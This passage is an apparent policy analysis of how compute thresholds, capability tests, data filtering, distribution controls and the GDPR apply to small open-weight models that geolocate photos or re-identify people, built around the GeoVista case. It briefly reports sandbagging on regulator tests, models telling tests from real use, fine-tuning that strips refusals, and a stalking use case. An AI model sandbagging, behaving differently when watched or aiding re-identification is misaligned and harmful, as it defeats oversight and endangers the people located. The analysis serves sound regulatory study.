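The compute for GeoVista's fine-tuning depends on how much text the model read and wrote, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose each of the 2,000 worked examples was 10,000 tokens long and the team went through them three times. That makes 60 million tokens and about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the reinforcement learning, suppose the model made eight attempts at each of the 12,000 images and each attempt took 20,000 tokens, or 1.92 billion tokens in all. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes another six:

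8 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (1.92 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GeoVista's fine-tuning (estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| EU marker for a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| One third of the base model's training compute | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (estimate) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10²⁶ |

The fine-tuning used about 0.013% of the base model's training compute, and the one-third threshold is about 2,600 times higher. Even if the assumptions are too low by a factor of 100, the fine-tuning would still have used less than 4% of the base model's compute, and it would remain below the fixed threshold for fine-tuners who don't know the original compute.

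Alibaba is therefore the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk. It released this version under a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, so it probably qualifies for the open-source exemption and has to produce only the copyright policy and the training-data summary. It has until 2 August 2027 to do so, because it released the model in January 2025 and that deadline applies to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The provider of a small model released today has the same duties from the start, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

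The GeoVista team probably isn't a regulated provider. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and someone could argue that raising city accuracy from 33% to 73% is a significant change in capabilities no matter how little compute it took. Even if the Commission accepted that argument, the team would have to provide little more than a description of its changes. The duties for providers don't apply to a stalker who downloads the finished model, because he places nothing on the market.

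Training a face-recognition network of about a million parameters takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This estimate assumes 30 million single-photo passes, with recognition taking 0.44 billion operations per photo and training taking three times as many. The total is less than one two-millionth of the 10²³ marker, and PYMNTS notes that a model built for one specific task isn't general-purpose anyway, so neither tier applies to its developer.

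### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to fewer models than the EU law. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Alibaba earns far more than that, but the revenue test applies only to frontier developers, and training Qwen2.5-VL-7B took about 1% of the compute threshold for a frontier model.

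Unlike the EU's one-third rule, California's definition adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by stopping just short of 10²⁶ operations and doing the rest as fine-tuning. For a small model the addition makes no difference, because fine-tuning compute of 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations is only about 0.013% of the original 10²⁴.

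Misuse of these models is just as far from meeting the harm test. According to the National Law Review, the minimum is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A man's use of a model to find his former partner meets no part of this definition, since there is one victim and he directs the model himself. Unmasking 100,000 accounts would probably not meet it either, because loss of privacy is neither an injury nor property damage, and any violence that followed would happen in separate incidents.

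Even a covered company has considerable freedom under the law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the law sets no particular safety standard, but requires large developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover a serious 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI, which happened in the law's first year.

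Legislators knew that the law left out smaller models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the act, includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation, but only because they might pose catastrophic risks. The Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year from January 2027. It must keep them aimed at models and developers "at the frontier", so it can't use the review to bring in a model that runs on a gaming graphics card.

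New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also combines a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most powerful models. The laws also base their idea of harm on many deaths or very large losses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the California and New York laws put duties only on model developers, not on people who misuse the models.

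California may soon drop the size limit. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 2026 announcement by the Governor of California, recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to release. If the legislature agrees, the standards could cover developers of small models. But the announcement concentrates on catastrophic risk, models that escape from test environments, and AI that designs its own successors. Unless the standards mention privacy, a developer could meet them without checking whether its model can work out where a photo was taken.

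### The federal proposals

No federal law sets a compute threshold for these models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

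The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This might help someone whose address a chatbot published unprompted, but it would help much less if a stalker had asked for the address, because the model would have done what its user intended.

Anthropic's draft bill has a narrower harm test. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures and excludes the same privacy harms.

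### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds intended them to address large-scale risk, not stalking. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, proposed them as a first filter. A regulator can't examine every model closely, so it needs a quick way to choose which ones to examine. Training compute is easy to calculate and check, and it tends to rise with general capability. Under this proposal, tests of a selected model's capabilities should then determine which precautions its developer has to take.

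The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues that rules against algorithmic discrimination and rules against cyberattacks concern different systems and companies, so they need different tests for who is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor had requested, called thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advised lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a threshold. By that standard, SB 53 is reasonably well designed, because it is meant to prevent catastrophes and covers the models its drafters thought most likely to cause them.

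A compute threshold also keeps the number of models a regulator has to examine manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10²⁶. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. A regulator could probably examine a few hundred models. A threshold low enough to include GeoVista's base model would cover many more. The leaderboard Puri used for one year's trend already listed over 5,000 open models.

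When a compute threshold is used as a first filter, later tests can correct the mistake of selecting a harmless large model, but a small model that is good at finding people is never tested if the filter passes over it. This is acceptable when dangerous ability rises reliably with compute, but for geolocation it doesn't. GeoVista named the right city more often than GPT-5, even though Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 65 times the figure for GeoVista's base model.

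### Whether compute still tracks capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk even for general-purpose models, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her complaint that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". GeoVista's web searches are one such improvement.

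Pistillo and Villalobos proposed ways to repair compute thresholds, and two of them can be tried on a small model. One is for regulators to allow for distillation and related techniques, which they estimated can reduce the training compute a model needs by up to about a factor of ten. Applying the full factor to Qwen2.5-VL-7B would bring its adjusted total to about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is at the EU threshold and a tenth of California's. That adjustment would be generous, since the estimate is a maximum and applies only to models built with those techniques.

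They also recommended counting the compute that a model uses when it answers. Using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount on an answer can make up for training the model with about 100 times less compute. On a home computer, a question that normally takes a minute to answer would then take between 1.7 and 17 hours. A company with millions of customers couldn't spend that long on each question, but a stalker with one target could leave his computer running overnight. Nobody knows whether the same trade-off applies to identifying the person behind an anonymous account, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't predict how long strangers will run it.

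Even the word "frontier" no longer implies a large amount of compute. In one of California's main policy documents, Bommasani and colleagues listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the notable frontier models of March 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, few enough to fit on one gaming card. If Alibaba trained its underlying language model on the same 18 trillion tokens as the rest of the Qwen2.5 family, the compute comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below every threshold for the largest models. California's later law therefore does not classify it as a frontier model.

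Stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved in training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital 2026) reports him saying that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributed this to rapid progress in training methods. As an example of how much later training can add, the article reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

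If the statement is right, most of those Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, which counts compute used for reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because training one model above the threshold is enough. The forum commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of the models that fall below SB 53's. Kaplan's figures are therefore a serious problem for the 10²⁶ threshold, but a smaller one for using compute as a first filter, since legislators can lower the threshold.

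Lowering the compute threshold would help with catastrophic risks more than with privacy. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warned that focusing on the most advanced capabilities diverts attention from smaller, specialised tools that may do significant harm. But their list of eight kinds of risk, which includes discrimination and toxic content, has no separate entry for privacy. A legislature that lowered its threshold and copied that list would bring smaller models under the law without adding privacy as a separate harm.

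Legislators would also have to keep lowering the threshold. An early draft of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done this automatically by covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little compute it used. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold each year. At that rate, matching such a model would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years, which is within the range used to train models that run on one graphics card. A threshold tied to a fixed ability to find people would have to fall much further. For geolocation it would already have to be no higher than 10²⁴ FLOP, and for face recognition it would be around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a gaming card can perform in less than an hour.

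## Using other triggers and release controls for models

If compute thresholds miss small models, legislators could still regulate the models themselves. They could lower the threshold, replace it with a rule based on what a model can do or who made it, require safeguards that stay in the weights, or restrict distribution. GeoVista is a useful test case for each option because it has about 7 billion parameters, runs on one gaming graphics card and named the right city for 73% of its test images.

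### Lowering the compute threshold

Puri estimated how much compute an attacker would need to run four harmful campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters, and compared this with the compute needed for five ordinary workloads. The campaigns were based on real cases: a phishing fraud against one company's staff, a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets on the Brexit referendum, phone scams with cloned voices, and fake nude images. Puri reports that every ordinary workload needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop legitimate business and research.

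None of the campaigns involved re-identification or geolocation, but a rough figure for GeoVista is easy to add. Suppose it processes 20,000 tokens per photo, the same assumption as for its training. At two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

| Task | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 employees | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
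| Locating one photo with GeoVista (estimate) | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Writing the Brexit tweets (estimate) | 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Locating 1,000 photos with GeoVista (estimate) | 3.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

The estimate for the tweets follows from Puri's assumptions about the number and length of posts and the size of the model. It is higher than Puri's figures for transcribing calls and screening email, so the claim about every workload seems too strong. The ranges still overlap enough to support the conclusion. A limit that stopped someone from locating 1,000 photos would also stop a laboratory from predicting a few hundred protein structures, and no workable limit could stop someone from locating one photo.

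These figures mostly describe running models, whereas compute-threshold laws count training. Lowering a training threshold causes a similar problem. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would cover GeoVista's base model, but not the fine-tuning that made GeoVista good at finding places. If the law added the base model's compute to the fine-tuning compute, it would cover GeoVista, but also every version of the base model that a business had adapted to answer customer emails.

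A threshold for the fine-tuning alone would have to be about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that much computation in 15 days. A company would use about the same amount to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 billion tokens of its own documents.

Bommasani and colleagues note that a threshold can be based on the number of users instead of compute, and advise lawmakers to be ready to replace a measure that stops working. For a downloadable model, the nearest equivalent is the number of downloads. A download threshold would direct attention to popular models, but it could miss a stalking tool, which can do serious harm with a few hundred users.

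### Testing for the capability

A capability-based trigger would apply to any model that scored above a set level on a test of how well it finds people. The test could measure how often the model comes within 100 m and 1 km of a photo's true location, and what share of people it correctly re-identifies when 99% of its matches are right. Testers should give the model the tools an attacker would, such as web search. Running the same tests on existing chatbots would show how much capability the new model adds.

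The developer would also have to test the model after fine-tuning. GeoVista's base model named the right city for 33% of images, so it would have passed a 60% limit that GeoVista itself exceeds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends this worst-case approach. Under the framework, developers estimate what a well-resourced person could get out of the weights, and test again after any material change, such as new tools.

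Few developers test their open-weight models with fine-tuning attacks before release. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

Tse and colleagues would require only simplified tests and self-governance for models well below the frontier. This makes sense only if developers measure the distance from the frontier separately for each task, because a model that is behind overall can still lead on one task. GeoVista, for example, beat GPT-5 at identifying cities from images.

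An existing benchmark shows what part of a privacy test might look like. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,198 photos that people had sorted by how precisely the location should be given. For about 40% of the photos, the right answer was vaguer than a country or no answer at all, and for about as many, an exact place was acceptable. Four open-weight models with 3 to 11 billion parameters were too precise in 23% to 44% of their valid answers.

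However, the benchmark measures how precise a location the model discloses, not whether it is correct, so a confident wrong address counts as too precise. A model trained to withhold locations would score well even if it could find the street once someone removed that training. The test suits chatbots, which their developers control, but a regulator of open-weight models needs to know what the model can do.

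Testing every variant is even harder. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Casper and colleagues list evaluation at this scale among the field's unsolved problems. By the estimate above, running GeoVista on its 1,142 test images takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly an hour on a gaming card. Testing 200,000 models of that size would take 100 cards about three months. Repeating GeoVista's fine-tuning on each model before testing it would take the same cards about 82 years.

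A regulator could therefore have variants quickly screened in the form they were uploaded, but worst-case tests would be feasible only for a limited number of base models. Hosting sites could run the screen, starting with models advertised for geolocation, and developers or a government institute such as AISI could run the worst-case tests.

A developer can also miss the capability or hide it. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Gemma models looked poor at geolocation partly because they often failed to answer, and the 4-billion-parameter REVERSE model was much less accurate without its tools. Puri warns that a developer acting in bad faith could train a model to do badly on the regulator's test while keeping the ability for real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Independent testers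 with secret questions would make cheating harder, but they could still miss an ability that appears only after someone else fine-tunes the model.

### Regulating by developer

An entity-based rule applies to companies instead of models, for example to every developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research. A company's safety practices affect all its models, including those it never releases, so it makes some sense to regulate those practices directly. The rule also stays relevant when training becomes more efficient, and it spares small businesses the paperwork.

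An entity-based rule could cover some small models that a compute threshold would miss. A rule based on revenue alone, without SB 53's compute threshold, would cover Alibaba and require it to test Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

But the rule would miss a small team that turned the model into a specialised tool. A few people with no revenue could repeat GeoVista's fine-tuning with the free base model, some worked examples and 12,000 photos. Open-weight models often pass between many people in several countries, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm. Lowering the revenue limit enough to cover small teams would remove the main practical advantage of an entity-based rule.

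Regulators could instead require large developers to estimate how much cheap fine-tuning would improve their models at finding people. This puts the duty on companies that can run the tests before release. Requiring them to prevent the improvement would be reasonable only if they had safeguards that survived fine-tuning.

### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so a team that trained a model to locate landmarks might accidentally remove its privacy refusals.

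Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, and tamper-resistant training is meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring it. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other teams attacked these methods, even the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates to the model's weights). Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

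Filtering the training data lasts longer, because the model never learns the material. The strongest evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, close in size to GeoVista, with and without documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two suspect terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check, which used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

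The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the earlier safeguards withstood.

Later research supports filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and suppressed medical knowledge during training. With this method, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one on medical papers. Suppression trades off against performance on the text the developer wants to keep, but the trade-off improved as models grew.

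Even 10,000 steps is a low barrier in absolute terms. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues expect that obtaining good text about biological weapons would be harder than doing the computing, because making a harmless substitute dataset and its tests cost over $200,000.

Geolocation doesn't face that obstacle, because millions of photos with coordinates are free online. By the earlier estimate, GeoVista's training already involved about 2 billion tokens, over six times the most that O'Brien and colleagues tested. The two kinds of training are not directly comparable, however.

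### Filtering ordinary knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. This would explain why it worked for biology, while other teams had mixed results filtering out toxic language, which a model can produce without any special knowledge.

Geolocation depends on facts such as which language is on a sign, which side of the road people drive on and where a certain species of palm grows. These facts appear in news reports, novels, travel guides and holiday photos. Profiling relies on equally common knowledge about jobs, schools and dialects. A developer can remove most virology from the training data by discarding 8% of the documents, but removing every document that mentions a place would leave very little to train on.

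A narrower training-data filter could remove geotagged photos and guides to working out where a picture was taken. This might make the base model less accurate at geolocation, though nobody seems to have measured by how much, and fine-tuning could cheaply restore the missing knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a related difficulty with information that has both good and bad uses. Developers want to control how the model behaves towards users, but filtering is a crude way to do that because it removes the underlying ability.

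Filtering is even less effective when a model can use tools. The filtered biology models could answer questions about dangerous subjects when O'Brien and colleagues gave them the abstract of a relevant paper. Another safeguard resisted this, but no safeguard they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. GeoVista is designed to look things up, so a version trained on little data about Brazilian towns could still search for the name on a shopfront.

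O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model probably adds little when a person could find the same information with the same search tool. This is less reassuring for geolocation, because someone who doesn't notice a sign, or doesn't recognise its script, doesn't know what to search for, and the model supplies that step.

### Controlling distribution

A licence could forbid people to locate or identify others without their consent, but such terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Tse and colleagues warn that use restrictions often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the result.

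Hosting sites have more practical power because many people get their models from a few of them. Bengio and colleagues think that removing a model from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. Removal does not stop people who already have a copy or know where else to find one. Puri reports that people downloaded DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and that other sites offered copies after the original repository closed. At four bits per parameter, GeoVista takes up a little over 4 gigabytes, so anyone can share it on a cheap memory stick.

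A site also has to find the models it wants to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break its content rules. A geolocation model may not break any of them, since the same weights could be used in a travel app. Researchers are working on ways to trace a variant to its base model. These methods could help a site find new uploads of a model it had already removed, but a determined uploader can evade them.

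Tse and colleagues suggest that distribution platforms could check their users' identities. This might be worthwhile for a few especially dangerous models, but it would be a large burden for popular general-purpose ones. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b's downloads from Hugging Face alone at over 3 million a month. Identity checks would also not cover copies that people share privately.

Developers have more control over a model before the first public copy exists. In a staged release, they give the model to selected testers first and to everyone else later. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then offered the model more widely as an online service, and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations.

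Özcan and colleagues would make the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety. For a small geolocation model, either approach would give testers time to measure the capability and warn people about it. But the developer loses most of its control when it publishes the weights, and another developer could publish a similar model without waiting.

### What suppression would cost

Any effective control would also affect people who use these capabilities for good. Human-rights investigators work out where videos were filmed to check whether an atrocity happened where a witness says it did. In 2018, journalists at BBC Africa Eye matched a mountain ridge in a video to satellite images and showed that soldiers had killed two women and two children in northern Cameroon. Europol publishes pictures of objects from the backgrounds of child-abuse images and asks the public where the objects come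 from. A family searching for a missing relative may have only one recent photo to work from.

There is little published evidence on how much small models help with this work, but being able to run them privately is a clear advantage. An investigator may hold a video from someone who would be in danger if a chatbot company kept a copy and a government obtained it. Bengio and colleagues note that people who run open-weight models on their own devices can avoid sending sensitive data to anyone else.

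Privacy auditing requires the same capabilities. A hospital that plans to publish patient interviews has to check whether a stranger could identify the patients, preferably before the text leaves its own computers. Wen and Li's redaction tool, which marks the passages that help identify someone, is a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. A developer that suppressed re-identification in small models might also make tools like this harder to build.

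Chen and colleagues found that suppression can be blunt. Giving Llama-3.2-11B a general privacy instruction reduced the share of answers that were too precise from 41% to 24%, but raised the share that were needlessly vague from 21% to 41%. A more selective method, which adjusts the model's internal activity according to what the photo shows, reduced both shares from their original levels, to 28% and 18% respectively.

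That method works only while a company runs the model, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it. It also doesn't account for who is asking. Under these rules, the model should give its vaguest answer about a photo of a child in a private bedroom, even to a detective trying to find the child.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. Police forces and large newsrooms would probably qualify as trusted users. A freelance reporter or a missing woman's sister would have more trouble proving that they should qualify, while a stalker could download an unfiltered model without having to qualify at all.

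## Applying data-protection law to inferences about people

Data-protection law applies whatever the size of the model. A hypothetical case illustrates how far its duties extend to guesses about people. A marketing company in Lyon downloads a model with 27 billion parameters and runs it over the public posts of 200,000 members of a cookery forum. One member, who uses a pseudonym, has complained about the price of blood-sugar test strips and about a tram line that stops running too early. The model infers that she lives in Grenoble and probably has diabetes. The company adds both inferences to a list it sells to insurers and food brands.

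The GDPR applies to this company. The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has ruled on most of the questions in this case.

### Whether a guess is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers in an accountancy exam, that this includes opinions and assessments. Its 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), reproduced by Lexploria, restates that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. "Probably has diabetes" relates to the woman by its content, because it describes her health, and by its purpose, because the company recorded it so that others could decide what to sell her.

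An inference that someone is ill is personal data even if she is healthy. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people a right to have errors corrected. Both rules would be pointless if false information fell outside the law. This matters for small models because Gemma-3-27B got about a quarter of the facts wrong in the online texts that Oh and colleagues used. Someone whom a model wrongly names as the owner of an account can also demand a correction, even though she wrote none of the posts.

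A probability is harder to correct. If the list gives the woman an 80% chance of having diabetes, the company can reply that the figure is accurate because it expects one in five people with that score not to have the disease. She would probably do better to ask for erasure under Article 17 or object to the processing under Article 21.

The company might also cite *YS* (C-141/12), in which the Court held in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. The comparison is weak because the official applied the law to facts already in the file, whereas the model produced a new claim about the woman's health.

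### Responsibility and legal basis

The company in Lyon decides why and how to process the data, so under Article 4(7) it is the controller and has most of the duties. An insurer that buys the list becomes a controller for its own use of the list.

The model's developer is probably not a controller of these inferences. The Court has sometimes spread responsibility widely, holding in *Fashion ID* (C-40/17) that a shop with Facebook's Like button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. But a developer that publishes weights receives no data from the people who download them and has no say in whose posts they analyse.

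Article 6 requires a legal basis for any processing. The company has not asked for consent, so it would have to rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). To do so, it must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue that interest, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. Making money can count as a legitimate interest, as the Court confirmed in 2024 in a case about a Dutch tennis association (C-621/22).

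The company would struggle to meet the last condition. In *Meta* (C-252/21), the Court found in 2023 that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it to use their data to personalise advertising without their consent. The forum member has even less reason to expect profiling by a company she has never heard of.

Her posts being public weighs somewhat in favour of processing them, but does not permit every use. In *Google Spain* (C-131/12), the Court treated a search engine's list of results about a person as a serious interference with privacy, partly because it connected facts that others could have connected only with great difficulty. American courts had protected practical obscurity for much the same reason. Estimating how many forum members live in Grenoble and then deleting the individual records might therefore be lawful, while selling each member's home city to strangers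 probably would not be.

### Inferred health

The law protects health data more strictly than location data. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data, which include health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition in Article 9 of the GDPR can cover inferred traits. In *OT* (C-184/20), a Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. The declarations did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could deduce it from the partner's name, and the Court held that this was enough for Article 9 to apply.

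In *Meta*, the Court added that it does not matter whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. The inference does not have to be certain either. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the Court ruled in 2024 that an online order for non-prescription medicines was health data about the customer, even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else.

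The company's best remaining argument is Article 9(2)(e), an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". But the woman published only a remark about test strips, not a diagnosis. In *Schrems* (C-446/21), a man had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his orientation for advertising. The woman's remark disclosed less than his, so it is unlikely to allow the company to infer her diagnosis. Without her explicit consent, the company should not record the inference.

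The drawback of this broad reading is that almost any collection of posts might contain special-category data, because a language model can infer illness from shopping lists, working hours and complaints about sleep. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference makes regulating data by category unworkable, and that the law should be based on use, harm and risk instead. His objection is strongest for the forum's operator, which stores the posts and has no interest in anyone's health, but it doesn't help the company in Lyon, which set out to record illnesses.

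### Notice and automated decisions

Article 14 requires a controller that gets data about a person from another source to tell that person, normally within a month. In a case about Hungarian COVID-19 certificates (C-169/23), the Court applied this article to data that an authority had generated itself, so it also covers inferences produced by a company's own model. The article makes an exception where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but the company would have trouble using it because it could message all 200,000 members through the forum.

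The notice only has to name the categories of data, such as "health" and "location". The woman has to make an access request under Article 15 to find out that her entry in the list includes "probably has diabetes".

Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An inference in a database is not normally a decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), however, a lender had turned someone down after receiving a poor score from a credit agency, and the Court held in 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If an insurer's software raises the premium of everyone on the diabetes list, the company that compiled the list is therefore also making automated decisions. Article 22(4) forbids such decisions based on special categories of data unless the person has explicitly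 consented or the law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest.

Article 22 would rarely apply to choosing which recipe advertisement to show her, because the effect would rarely be significant enough. It also does not apply when an employee at the insurer really weighs the evidence, but having an employee who always follows the list does not prevent it from applying.

Where Article 22 applies, the person can ask for an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by describing how different data would have changed the result. If it claims a trade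 secret, a regulator or court decides how much she may see.

A language model can write an explanation of its inference, but that explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The company could delete the remark about test strips, run the same model again and see whether the inference changes. This is easier with a downloaded model than with a chatbot whose operator may replace the model at any time.

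### When anonymous data become personal

All these duties apply only if the woman is identifiable, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Under the test in Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, a controller must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, including singling them out. The factors include cost, time, the technology available and technological developments.

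The leading case is *Breyer* (C-582/14, 2016), about German government websites that logged visitors' IP addresses. The sites did not know who the visitors were, but the internet providers did, and the Court held that the addresses could be personal data if the sites had a legal way to obtain the names. The Court said that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it takes "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and man-power", so that the real risk of identification is insignificant (quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman, 2025).

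Language models reduce the effort needed to identify people. An investigator working by hand, at four hours per interview, would need 5,000 hours to try to identify everyone in Anthropic's 1,250 published interviews, or more than two and a half years of full-time work. At the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid for their agent, the same attempt would cost $1,250 to $5,000. Li and colleagues verified 53 identifications in this collection, so each would cost roughly $24 to $94. This estimate is approximate because the costs and the success rate come from different experiments, but few courts would call $94 per identification disproportionate.

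A publisher could then argue only that the risk is insignificant, since about 96% of the interviewees had no verified identification. The Court has set no percentage threshold, but 53 verified identifications in one small collection are a lot to dismiss. The same unaltered transcripts might reasonably have passed as anonymous in 2020 and be personal data in 2026. The test covers any tool that people are likely to use, so this conclusion holds whether or not small models can yet carry out the whole attack.

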